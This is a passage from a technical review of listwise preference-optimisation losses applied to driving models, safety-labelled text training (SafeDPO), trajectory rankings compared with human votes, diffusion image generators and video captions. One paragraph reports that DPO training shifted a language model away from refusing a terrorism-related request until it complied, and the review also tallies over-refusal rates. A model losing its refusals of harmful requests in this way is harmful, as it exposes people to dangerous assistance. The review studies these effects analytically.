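That is true at the start of training, when all the scores are zero, but the effect later reverses. Because β multiplies the score difference, a high β also makes the loss small sooner. At β = 0.35, the loss gives the expert action nine-to-one odds over a rejected action once its probability has risen about 530-fold relative to the other's. At β = 0.12, the same odds require a factor of about 90 million. This agrees with DPO's derivation, in which β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In theory, then, a higher β in dangerous scenes keeps the policy closer to where it started.

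An additive margin, such as the one that Azevedo and colleagues scale with rank distance, works differently. It raises the lead that the better action needs and leaves the maximum gradient unchanged. The table shows how hard the loss pushes a single pair apart, after the expert action's probability has risen by different factors relative to the rejected one's:

| Setting | No change yet | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
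|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| β = 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| β = 0.12, margin of 2 | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.092 |

The high β gives the strongest push at first, but beyond a factor of about 360 it pushes less than the low β. The margin can at most double the initial push, but it keeps pushing for much longer. Raising β makes sense for learning quickly from rare scenes, although giving those scenes more weight in the loss would do the same without changing the target. A margin is better for making dangerous actions very unlikely.

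In practice, β may not control drift as the theory predicts. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, varied β for two pairwise losses on Llama-3.1 and found that higher values did not reliably keep the model closer to its starting point.

### Probability collapse

SimPO's experiments showed that the preferred response can become less probable during training, because the loss depends only on score differences. Li and colleagues call this probability collapse, and other researchers call it likelihood displacement. A driving model with this problem might learn to score stopping at a red light above driving through it, and still stop less often than before.

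Suppose a model approaching a red light stops with probability 40%, slows without stopping with probability 20% and drives through at full speed with probability 10%. The remaining 30% covers every action that is not in the ranking. Here are two policies that training could produce:

| | Before training | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (expert) | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Slow without stopping | 20% | 6% | 2% |
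| Full speed | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Anything else | 30% | 33.7% | 77.9% |
| Listwise loss, β = 0.35 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Same, plus likelihood term, λ = 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.02 | 1.13 |

Each of the three ranked actions is three times as probable under policy A as under policy B. The common factor of three adds the same constant to every score, so the two policies have the same listwise loss. But policy B stops half as often as the original model, and 78% of the time it takes an action that no one ranked.

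The loss pushes the expert action's score upwards, but the score can still fall because all actions share the network's parameters, so lowering a rejected action's score can also lower the expert's. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces the worst failures to pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses are similar. Driving actions made by altering the expert action are likely to be similar to it.

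The lost probability can also go to the opposite of what the developer wanted. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), the language model Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply. Collapse can also be delayed, as in the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), where the preferred response's DPO score rose briefly and then fell steadily.

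### Keeping the preferred output probable

The second term of the PL-DPO-NLL loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the expert action, much like the supervised term in PRO. Li and colleagues took the idea from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). In its experiments on GSM8K, the log-probability of correct solutions fell during ordinary DPO training and rose when the loss included an NLL term.

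In the red-light example, the term correctly gives policy A the lower loss. It does not rule out policy B, whose total of 1.13 is still far below the starting value of 1.88. With λ at 0.1, the term steadily pushes the expert action's probability upward but sets no minimum for it.

The likelihood term's strength relative to the ranking loss also depends on the scene. At the start of training with three candidates, the ranking loss pushes up the expert's log-probability by two-thirds of β, which is 0.08 in normal driving and 0.23 at a red light. The likelihood term adds 0.1 in both, so imitation provides more than half of the upward push in normal driving and 30% in the most dangerous scenes.

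Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, protect the rejected responses as well. They work with pairs of text responses and no reference model, and their loss has three parts. The first is a likelihood term on the preferred response. The second is a penalty on any token of the rejected response whose probability π(t) gets very low:

$$\lambda_l\,\Big[\log\big(1+\exp(-\log\pi(t)-\delta)\big)\Big]^{p}$$

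With the paper's settings (λ_l = 0.1, δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5), a token with a probability of 50% adds only 0.01 to this penalty, while one at 1% adds 2.1 and one at 0.01% adds 18. The penalty is included because rejected responses are often partly sound, like the wrong maths solutions that caused trouble for PRO. The third part separates the two responses, but it drops to zero once the preferred response's average log-probability leads by 1.5, whereas the Plackett-Luce and sigmoid losses keep pushing responses apart however large the lead.

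On Gemma3-4B, SLIME scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, against 5.15 for DPO and 5.03 for SimPO. Removing the likelihood term, which protects the preferred response, lowered SLIME's score to 5.21. Removing the penalty on rare tokens had a smaller effect, lowering it to 5.74. On the harder Arena-Hard prompts, SLIME's lead over DPO with Gemma was within the error margins, and DPO scored higher with Llama3.2-3B. Preference training with SimPO lowered Gemma's Arena-Hard score from 7.6 to 0.7, which Afanasyev and Iov attribute to the preferred responses losing probability. They trained only on pairs, so the effect of these safeguards on a full ranking is unknown.

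### Driving results in one town and in eight

Li and colleagues tested each model five times on each of 12 simulated routes. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, reduced for each infraction. An infraction score of 1 means no infractions.

| Training | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 53.74 | 63.0% | 0.869 |
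| Pairwise DPO | 55.63 | 63.5% | 0.880 |
| Listwise DPO | 55.87 | 64.0% | 0.880 |
| Listwise, β by scene | 56.42 | 64.3% | 0.887 |
| Listwise, β by scene, likelihood term | 58.26 | 65.9% | 0.891 |

The full ranking adds 0.24 points to pairwise DPO, while the likelihood term adds 1.84. Li and colleagues did not combine pairwise DPO with the likelihood term, so the ranking may not be necessary for the best result. They argue that setting β by scene made the car too cautious until the likelihood term restored its route completion, but in their results completion had risen slightly, from 64.0% to 64.3%, before that term was added.

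They also varied λ with β fixed at 0.2 in every scene. The driving score was 55.87 without the likelihood term, peaked at 58.26 with λ = 0.1, and fell to 53.79 with λ = 1, where the model went back to imitating the expert. The score is also 58.26 in the last row of the table, where β varies by scene. Either varying β adds nothing once the likelihood term is present, or one of the two results is listed with the wrong settings. Li and colleagues write that the expert actions lost probability without the term, but they publish no measurements of this.

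The same group had already applied a Plackett-Luce loss to driving in *Multi-PrefDrive* (2025), using 148,080 lists of actions. On CARLA's Town 04, the resulting model improved overall performance by 11%, cut collisions with infrastructure by 84% and obeyed every traffic signal.

*Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of text prompts, gave the PL-DPO-NLL model a harder test on 16 routes in eight towns, many of them at night or in rain or fog. The model scored 32.49, while the original LMDrive, the open driving model it was fine-tuned from, scored 32.54. The fine-tuned model had fewer infractions but completed less of each route, and both differences were within the error margins. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to training only in Town01, and suggest that gains there came with losses in the other towns.

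With five runs per route, this study's 95% confidence intervals for the two models were about ±3 points. The earlier study reports no intervals, but if its results were similarly noisy, the differences of 0.24 and 0.55 points in the table could easily be due to chance, and even the total gain of 4.5 points is not much larger than the uncertainty.

Changing the text input helped far more than changing the weights. Causal Scene Narration rewrites the model's instructions to link the planned manoeuvre to nearby hazards, for example by telling the model to turn left but first yield to a pedestrian crossing five metres away. This raised the original model's score to 42.67 and the fine-tuned model's to 40.45. The same facts without the linking words gave 38.71 and 39.38, so most of the benefit came from the information itself. The simulator supplied that information directly, whereas a real car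 would have to get it from its sensors. The result still suggests that these models often failed because they had missed a hazard or its relevance, which ranking actions corrects only indirectly.

### SafeDPO and binary safety labels

For text, a simpler approach is to label each response as safe or unsafe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from pairs in which an annotator has chosen the more helpful response. This creates a problem, because the more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the harmful one. Their method changes the pairs before training:

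- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The rule follows from giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then never produces one, so any safe response beats any unsafe response, and the order of two unsafe responses is irrelevant. With h(k) = 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the loss on the changed pairs is

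$$L_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(1)-s(2)-(h(2)-h(1))\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

The scores are the same as in DPO, and Δ is a safety margin that applies only when the losing response is unsafe. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the optimal policy, since an unsafe response already has zero probability under that policy, but Δ does change the training. In the main experiments, with Δ = 10 and β = 0.1, a pair with an unsafe loser starts with over 99.99% of its maximum gradient weight, instead of the 50% it would have without the margin. At Δ = 50, helpfulness suffered. They explain that a very large margin keeps the weight near its maximum, so training keeps suppressing the unsafe response at full strength and can make the text degenerate.

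The dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, contains about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. The table compares SafeDPO with three versions of ordinary DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Two automatic scoring models produced the scores in the first two columns. Helpfulness is scaled so that the supervised starting model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness scores 10. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, that the model refused.

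| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful response wins | 38.6% | 10.0 | 0% |
| DPO, same, without unsafe winners | 50.5% | 9.0 | 0.4% |
| DPO, safer response wins | 76.8% | 1.0 | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.9 | 12.4% |

Removing the pairs with unsafe winners helped only a little. SafeDPO was already highly safe with Δ = 0, so swapping the pairs matters more than the margin. In a human evaluation on 100 questions, annotators judged 94% of SafeDPO's responses safe but only 50% helpful, compared with 43% and 87% for the starting model. They were instructed to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so part of the drop in helpfulness comes from the model declining harmful requests.

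Over-refusal is a real drawback, and SafeDPO has no likelihood term to keep the probability of preferred responses from collapsing. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2 with SafeDPO, that probability fell markedly. Across eight model families, both DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer, but the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Their own loss, Suan, counters this by penalising any change in either response's probability relative to the reference model.

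### What a binary label loses

SafeDPO's rule would discard comparisons between two unsafe actions, which make up three of the six comparisons in a driving list with one expert action and three rejected ones. The model would learn that stopping at a red light is better than running it, but not that running it at reduced speed is less dangerous than running it at full speed.

Ranking unsafe responses by risk may not matter much for a chatbot. Kim and colleagues assume that the starting model always gives some probability to a safe response, and they point out that a refusal can be that response. A car has no equivalent, because even braking can cause a crash. If every available action carries some risk, labelling them all unsafe gives the model no basis for choosing between them.

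Binary labels also make all harm equal. SafeDPO applies the same Δ to a mildly insulting reply as to instructions for a weapon. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, point to a way round this. They derive the safety margin from a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty C from every unsafe response, and mention richer safety labels as future work. If the penalty instead grew with the risk level, the same derivation would make the margin between two responses equal to the difference between their penalties. (The derivation assumes that the winner is the more helpful response, which no longer holds after a swap.)

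However, ranking unsafe actions can make some of them more probable. At the start of training on four candidates, the listwise loss pushes the expert action up by 0.75 and the worst action down by 1.08, before scaling by β and the learning rate. It also pushes the second candidate up by 0.42, because that candidate ranks above two of the other three. If the second candidate is slowing down at a red light without stopping, training can make this kind of violation more probable, whereas SafeDPO would only push it down.

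Comparing the expert with each rejected action separately, using a larger margin for higher risk levels, would avoid this while still treating full speed as worse than slowing down. Only the direct comparisons between dangerous actions would be lost. Neither the driving studies nor SafeDPO tested this combination. The nearest evidence comes from the version of DPO that prefers the safer response in each pair, because it also learns from pairs of unsafe responses. Adding a margin of Δ = 10 raised its share of safe responses from 76.8% to 93.9%, but SafeDPO was both safer (97.2%) and more helpful (4.9 against 3.4). However, this version of DPO also prefers the safer of two harmless responses, even when the other is more helpful, so the result does not show whether comparing unsafe responses helps or hurts.

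## Automatic driving rankings compared with human judgement

A program can rank driving trajectories by collision cost or risk level without anyone watching them, but people might rank them differently. Researchers can measure agreement by showing people pairs of trajectories and counting how often they choose the one the program ranked higher.

### A safety-first rule and 146 votes

Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, tested a very simple rule this way. BEV stands for bird's-eye view. A neural network turns camera and laser recordings into a map seen from above, with 200 by 200 cells. The program then moves the car along each candidate trajectory and computes three numbers:

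- a safety score, which starts at zero and falls at every step where the car overlaps a detected object or a walkway
- the distance from the end of the trajectory to the target
- the length of the path

The program compares the safety scores first. It compares distances only if the safety scores are equal, and lengths only if the distances are equal too. Under this rule, unlike the weighted cost that Azevedo and colleagues used, a better distance or length cannot make up for a lower safety score. In one scenario, driving over a walkway shortens the path from 75 to 69 but lowers the safety score by 71, so the longer path ranks higher, and it would still do so if the shortcut saved ten times as much.

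The researchers specified two trajectories by hand in each of seven scenarios. Twenty-one participants watched videos of both on the simplified map and chose one. One participant skipped a question, which left 146 votes:

| Main difference between the trajectories | Votes for the program's choice |
|---|---|
| 1. Collision with a vehicle | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| 2. Driving on a walkway | 21 of 21 (100%) |
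| 3. Length of the path | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| 4. Reaching the target or stopping short | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| 5. Distance left to the target | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| 6. Collision with a pedestrian | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| 7. Collision with a cyclist | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Overall, 84.9% of the votes matched the program's choice. The safety score alone would have matched 72.9%, distance 56.2% and path length 38.0%, compared with 50% for random choices.

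The single criteria were bound to do worse because the trajectories in each scenario differ mainly in one way. The safety scores are equal in three of the seven scenarios, and the researchers counted a tie as half a match. In the other four, 90% of the votes went to the trajectory with the better safety score.

The 84.9% also falls short of 100% more because participants disagreed with each other than because the rule made mistakes. In all seven scenarios, the program chose the trajectory that most participants preferred, so no rule that picks one trajectory per pair could have scored higher. But the set of pairs was small, and the researchers designed the pairs to be easy to interpret.

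The votes also do not show that safety should come before distance. A rule that compares distance first and safety second also scores 84.9%, because safety and distance never conflict in these scenarios. Pohl and colleagues recommend adding scenarios in which safety conflicts with reaching the target. The evidence for comparing distance before length comes from scenarios 4 and 5, where each vote was 15 to 6.

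The researchers do not state whether they fixed the rule before they saw the votes. They built the scenarios around the rule's criteria, which suggests that they did. However, they compared the rule with the alternatives on those same votes and had no second set of scenarios to check the result.

Agreement was lowest in scenario 7, where seven of 20 participants chose the trajectory that hits a cyclist. Pohl and colleagues suspect that these participants had trouble seeing the cyclist on the simplified map. In scenario 4, six participants preferred a straight path that stops short of the target over a lane change that reaches it, perhaps because the straight path looked simpler.

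### Larger tests and harder choices

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *The Reasonable Crowd*, collecting 40,560 judgements from 65 annotators on 1,682 pairs of simulated drives in 92 scenarios. Experts who had no access to these data wrote 14 driving rules and ranked them by priority. The rulebook matched the annotators' combined preference on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare, and left 118 pairs undecided. The median annotator matched the combined preference 84.1% of the time, only about five percentage points more than the rulebook.

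*ScenicRules* (2026) reached 80.9% on the same dataset with a different rulebook, which its designers also wrote independently of the data. In one of its failures, several pedestrians came close to the car, and the rules favoured an evasive manoeuvre such as a lane change, which would keep more distance. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. The repeller cost in Azevedo and colleagues' ranking has the same weakness, because it does not account for which road user is responsible either.

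Small changes in a rule's definition also affect the results. The rulebook checks whether the whole car is on the correct side of the road. Checking only the car's centre changed its preference on 69 pairs and lowered its accuracy by two points.

Agreement falls much further when good driving requires bending a rule. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li et al., 2025) tested EPDMS, a standard driving score that combines penalties for collisions and other violations with ratings for progress, lane keeping and comfort. EPDMS matched the human choice on only 41.4% of 1,166 pairs, which is worse than guessing. In a typical case, the human driver lost points for briefly leaving the lane to pass a stopped vehicle. The figure does not apply to ordinary driving, because Song and colleagues chose scenes where the human driver scored poorly on lane keeping or progress. The labels come from a single annotator, the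 paper's main author.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed the ambiguous pairs from this test set, leaving 862 pairs. EPDMS matched the labels on 56.5%. A vision-language model that first decides which rules apply in the scene and then scores each trajectory on those rules matched them on 82.8%.

Another method, choosing the trajectory closest to what the human driver did, matched the label in 70.5% of pairs. Every pair includes the human driver's trajectory, so this method always chooses it. The label therefore favours a different trajectory in about 30% of pairs. These scenes are unusually difficult, but the result shows that a recording of a human driver is an imperfect guide to what people prefer.

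### Ranking simulated traffic by its distance from a recording

Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, base their rankings on exactly this kind of recording. Their model simulates traffic with up to 128 road users, one movement token at a time. Their method, DPA-OMF, ranks the model's simulations by how closely they resemble what happened in the recorded scene:

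1. The model generates 64 simulations from the same starting situation.
2. At every time step, the program describes each road user by five features: whether it is in a collision, its distance from the road boundary, its clearance from other road users, its control effort and its speed. Their weights are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1.
3. For each road user, the program computes the difference in features between every time step of the simulation and every time step of the recording.
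4. It then finds the cheapest way to match the two sets of time steps. This is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost.
5. The sum of these costs over all road users is the simulation's distance from the recording.

In symbols, with N road users and T time steps, the distance is

$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\mu}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T}\mu_{tu}\,c\big(\phi_i(t),\phi_i^{*}(u)\big)$$

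Here φ_i(t) is the features of road user i at step t of the simulation, φ_i*(u) is its features at step u of the recording, and c is the weighted difference between them. The matching μ specifies how much of step t is matched to step u. Every step has a total weight of 1/T, so the program cannot match the whole simulation to a single step of the recording.

Suppose speed is the only feature and a recorded car travels at 10, 6 and 2 metres per second in three steps. In simulation A it travels at 10, 2 and 6, and in simulation B at 10, 8 and 4. Comparing the speeds step by step gives an average error of 2.67 for A and 1.33 for B. Under optimal transport, A's distance is zero because it has the same three speeds in a different order, while B's is still 1.33.

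This makes the score tolerant of a car that brakes slightly earlier or later than in the recording, but it also discards the order of events, which can be crucial in traffic. The collision feature partly compensates for this. If late braking causes a crash, the time steps in the crash match nothing in a collision-free recording, so the distance increases.

Tian and Goel rank 64 simulations, then pair the 16 closest with the 16 farthest and leave out the middle 32. They therefore train on only 16 of the ranking's 2,016 pairs. Because they use a pairwise loss, with a score like DPO's, they test an automatic ranking but not the Plackett-Luce loss.

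### Realism and the collision feature

The evaluation uses a realism score from a public traffic simulation challenge. It measures how probable the recorded scene is, judging by 32 simulations from the model. The interaction component covers collisions and distances between road users, and map compliance covers staying on the road. The last column is the average position error of the best simulation, in metres:

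| Training | Overall realism | Interaction | Map compliance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.721 | 0.778 | 0.815 | 1.398 |
| Pairs ranked by position error | 0.714 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 1.379 |
| Imitating the 32 closest simulations | 0.723 | 0.781 | 0.826 | 1.428 |
| DPA-OMF, all features | 0.739 | 0.786 | 0.867 | 1.413 |
| DPA-OMF, collision status only | 0.724 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 1.527 |
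| DPA-OMF, progress only | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.812 | 1.483 |
| DPA-OMF, comfort only | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.820 | 1.581 |

The full method improved realism most, mainly through better map compliance. This gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper prints identical component scores for DPA-OMF and Trajeglish, a much larger model, but different overall scores. One of the two rows probably contains a copying error.

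Ranking by collision status alone gave the highest interaction score, but overall realism rose by only 0.003 and the position error grew by 9%. Tian and Goel suggest that the original model already behaved reasonably well but had not learned to avoid collisions. They say collisions became more frequent when they ranked by progress or comfort alone, but they publish no collision rates.

In Tian and Goel's test, ranking by position error lowered realism because speeds and accelerations became less realistic. The interaction score rose slightly, which is compatible with Azevedo and colleagues' finding that ranking by end-point error alone reduced collisions.

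Ranking the model's own simulations also worked better than treating the recording as the winner and every simulation as a loser. Using the recording as the winner gave a realism of 0.720, and the trained model ranked its simulations in the same order as the optimal-transport distance only 52% of the time, against 84% for DPA-OMF. The model already gave the recording a much higher probability than its own simulations, so comparing them with the recording gave little information about which simulations were better.

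With only a few pairs per scene, DPA-OMF made the model less realistic, which Tian and Goel attribute to overoptimising an incomplete signal.

None of this shows that people prefer the simulations with the smallest distance. The realism score uses the same features as the ranking, so an improvement mainly confirms that the training worked. Tian and Goel write that the relationship between their score and human preference is "not strictly monotonic" and depends heavily on the features, so people can like a simulation less even when it is closer to the recording.

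Tian and Goel could have measured how often this happens, because they had five people rank 500 pairs of simulations. They report only the time taken per pair, which was 0.7 seconds with one road user and 42 seconds with 80. From these times they estimate that one person would need about 633 days to label their training data. This is a good argument for ranking automatically, but it is not evidence that the automatic rankings are right.

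### Predicting choices and improving outcomes

A ranking can be useful because it predicts what people would choose, or because training on it improves a measured outcome such as the collision rate. Sun and colleagues, who present DriveJudge, treat these as separate tests of a driving score. Pohl and colleagues' survey provides evidence that a ranking can predict human choices, but it covers only seven simple pairs, and they did not train a model. Tian and Goel show that training on their ranking makes simulated traffic more realistic, but this does not establish that the ranking agrees with people or that training on it reduces collisions. Azevedo and colleagues measured lower collision rates, which are better evidence of a safety improvement, but they did not compare their ranking with human choices.

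Success on one test does not guarantee success on the other. In the cyclist scenario, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes would give the safe trajectory odds of less than two to one. Pohl and colleagues' program always ranks that trajectory first, so if participants missed the cyclist, the program's ranking is better training data than the votes. In the *ScenicRules* example with the pedestrians, the human preference may be the better guide, because an abrupt lane change has risks that a clearance rule leaves out.

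*WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, evaluates 19 submitted models by their distance from the recorded trajectory and by a score based on expert ratings of several possible trajectories. These measures were only mildly correlated, and one of the models closest to the recordings had a lower expert-based score than most. Two of the models used reinforcement learning. The one rewarded with the expert-based score reached 7.99 out of 10 on that score, compared with 7.56 for the one rewarded for staying close to the recording, but their training data also differed.

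## Generated images ranked by users and video captions ranked by construction

The driving rankings came from formulas, and people only checked them. Image generators can learn from large public collections of user votes, where each vote is a choice between two images made from the same caption. In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) combine votes like these into ranked lists and train on them with a Plackett-Luce loss. They call their method Diffusion-LPO (listwise preference optimisation).

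### Scoring an image by how well the model removes noise

Most image generators of this kind are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to an image, from a trace to enough to hide it, and a neural network estimates the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps.

DPO needs the probability that the model assigns to a finished output. For text, this is easy to compute as the product of the token probabilities. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless different sequences of partly denoised images, and summing over all of them to get the image's probability is infeasible.

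*Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the pairwise method Diffusion-DPO, gets round this with the evidence lower bound, a quantity that never exceeds the log-probability. For a diffusion model, the bound depends on how badly the network estimates the noise, so the better it recovers an image from noise, the higher the bound for that image. To score the image y(k) for caption x, a program draws a noise level t and some noise ε(k), mixes the noise into the image, and measures the squared error of the network's estimate:

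$$z(k)=\alpha_t\,y(k)+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon(k),\qquad e_\theta(k)=\big\lVert \varepsilon(k)-\varepsilon_\theta(z(k),t,x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here α_t and σ_t set the proportions of image and noise. The program measures the reference model's error e_ref(k) on the same noisy image. The difference between the two errors then replaces the log-probability ratio in the DPO score:

$$s(k)=\beta\,\omega_t\,\big(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)-e_\theta(k)\big)$$

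The weight ω_t depends on the noise level, though developers often make it constant. A score is positive if the policy removes the noise more accurately than the reference model does. The score is an approximation, because the difference between two lower bounds may not equal the difference between the quantities they bound.

These scores go into the Plackett-Luce product in place of the old ones, and the loss L_list keeps its form. All the images in a list share a caption, so the normaliser still cancels. The next table shows two policies with made-up errors for three ranked images, taking βω_t as 1,000:

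| Image | Reference error | Policy A: error | Policy A: score | Policy B: error | Policy B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.120 | 0.118 | 2 | 0.130 | −10 |
| Second | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.142 | −12 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.128 | −3 | 0.140 | −15 |

Under policy A, the first image wins its stage with probability 0.876 and the second with 0.953, so the ranking has probability 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. Policy B has exactly the same loss, although it has become worse at denoising all three images, including the best one. This is the diffusion version of the probability collapse that Li and colleagues feared in driving models. *GDRO* (2026) writes the Plackett-Luce loss with diffusion scores and counters this collapse by adding a separate term that stabilises the likelihood of the top image.

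The scores are also noisier than those of a language model. The exact score is an average over all noise levels and all possible noise, but a training step uses a single draw for each image. An image's score can therefore be too high or too low by chance. The Plackett-Luce loss is convex in the scores, so these random errors make it larger on average than it would be with exact scores.

### Turning votes into a list

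Users of an image site usually compare two images at a time, and different users compare different pairs. If users prefer image A to B, B to C, and A to D, the first two votes give the order A, B, C. A program can then infer that A also beats C, even though no user compared them. Bai and colleagues call this implicit ranked information, and it is what a list adds to the separate votes. Image D belongs below A but could come second, third or fourth, and the Plackett-Luce loss requires a definite position.

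If users have preferred image A to B and B to C, and another user prefers C to A, the votes form a cycle and no ranking agrees with all of them. This can happen even when users are careful, because one person may choose the prettier image and another the one that fits the caption better. People who judge by the same criterion also produce cycles by chance. A program could still make a list by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes and sorting by score, so that the majority decides where votes conflict. However, an image that has won every vote then gets an infinite score, which will happen often when each image has only a few votes.

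Ties cause a different problem, because each stage of the Plackett-Luce model has exactly one winner. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) applies the model to AI-generated product images. It divides the images into a positive and a negative set and requires only that every positive image rank above every negative one, so it does not have to rank equals against each other.

A reward model avoids the difficulty because it gives each image a score, and a program can sort the scores. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the roughly one million entries in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image votes, cover only about 59,000 captions, or some 17 entries per caption. The paper groups the images for each caption into lists of up to 30 and scores them with PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic's votes. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization* (2024)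 also ranks images with reward models, averaging the results of several. It adds that collections of human votes go out of date quickly, because newer generators make better images than the ones people compared. But lists made this way are estimates of what users would choose, and any bias in the reward model affects every list.

### Lists against pairs for images

Bai and colleagues tested Diffusion-LPO on generating images from text, editing images and adapting to the tastes of individual users. It consistently beat pairwise DPO on visual quality and agreement with human preferences. The models they fine-tuned included Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open image generator that Diffusion-DPO had improved with 851,000 pairwise votes.

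Wang and colleagues' experiments help to explain where such gains might come from, although their own method, Diffusion LAIR, uses a different loss. LAIR turns the reward scores of a list into weights that add up to zero. It then trains the policy to denoise the images with positive weights better than the reference model does, and the others worse, up to a fixed limit. The researchers compared versions that kept different amounts of information about the list. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller model than SDXL, on 1,632 test captions. All three columns are the verdicts of automatic scoring models, and higher is better:

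| Training | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.24 | 0.274 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.50 | 0.277 | 0.35 |
| RankDPO | 21.64 | 0.278 | 0.40 |
| LAIR, order only | 21.73 | 0.282 | 0.58 |
| LAIR, best image only | 21.94 | 0.285 | 0.78 |
| LAIR, full reward scores | 21.99 | 0.286 | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues wrote their own implementation of RankDPO, the method from *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization*. It uses the order of the whole list and slightly outperforms Diffusion-DPO in their comparison. The improvement may not come from using lists, because Diffusion-DPO learned from human votes and the other methods learned from PickScore.

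The bottom three rows share a loss and a dataset. Training on only the best image's identity produced a better model than training on the full order, and using reward scores improved it slightly more. If the order of the lower images were valuable, the "order only" version should have beaten the "best image only" one. Song and colleagues' ablation of PRO also found little benefit in the lower ranks. One weakness of the test is that replacing the scores with equally spaced numbers between 0 and 1, which was done to remove the reward gaps, also changes how strongly the loss favours the top image.

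Longer lists made little difference. On a sample of 100 captions, LAIR reached a PickScore of 21.89 with two images per caption, 21.96 with up to 16 and 21.95 with up to 30. Pairs with reward scores were therefore enough to achieve most of the improvement over the original model.

### Captions made worse one error at a time

The other way to get a ranking is to construct the candidates in order, as Li and colleagues did by altering expert driving actions. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models that describe videos in detail. These models often get details wrong, and pairwise training doesn't account for how wrong a caption is. For a video of a dog playing with a toy, "a cat playing with a toy" is more accurate than "a cat playing with a child", but either would simply count as wrong if it were the losing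 caption in a pair.

Ranking captions that a model has written can be impossible. If the video shows an empty table, one caption may add a bowl of fruit and another a pitcher of water, and neither is better. Blume and colleagues avoid this by making each caption from the one before:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, expands the human description of a video into a long, detailed caption. This is the top of the chain.
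2. A program works out which types of error from a fixed list could apply to the caption, and picks one at random.
3. Claude rewrites the caption to include an error of that type, keeping the sentence structure and every earlier error. It may decline if the error doesn't fit.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 on the new caption.

A chain might begin with the caption "A woman in a red coat walks two dogs past a bakery." In the second caption the coat is blue, in the third there are also three dogs, and in the fourth the bakery is also replaced by a bank. The caption ranked k has k − 1 errors, including all those in the captions above it, so the order is known without an annotator. Because the captions have nearly the same length and wording, a model cannot tell them apart by style.

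The researchers made about 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections, PE-Video and MSR-VTT. They trained two small models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with the listwise DPO loss at β = 0.3, where the input x is the video and the prompt. They also added a likelihood term on the correct caption with a weight of 0.1, which worked best for Li and colleagues. Without this term, the models could no longer write properly. The captions' close similarity probably adds to this risk, and the same may be true of altered driving actions.

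### The full chain against its first two captions

Blume and colleagues compared the ranking loss with two others. Pairwise DPO learned from the first two captions in each chain. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) used the whole chain but ignored its order, treating the correct caption as the winner and the rest as equal losers. Claude then graded the models' captions out of ten against a reference caption, with these results on PE-Video:

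| Training | PerceptionLM: relevance | PerceptionLM: detail | Qwen2.5-VL: relevance | Qwen2.5-VL: detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.72 | 6.04 | 6.74 | 6.12 |
| Supervised | 6.35 | 5.60 | 7.31 | 7.24 |
| Pairwise DPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 7.25 |
| MPO | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.35 | 7.27 |
| Ranking | 7.67 | 7.72 | 7.46 | 7.40 |

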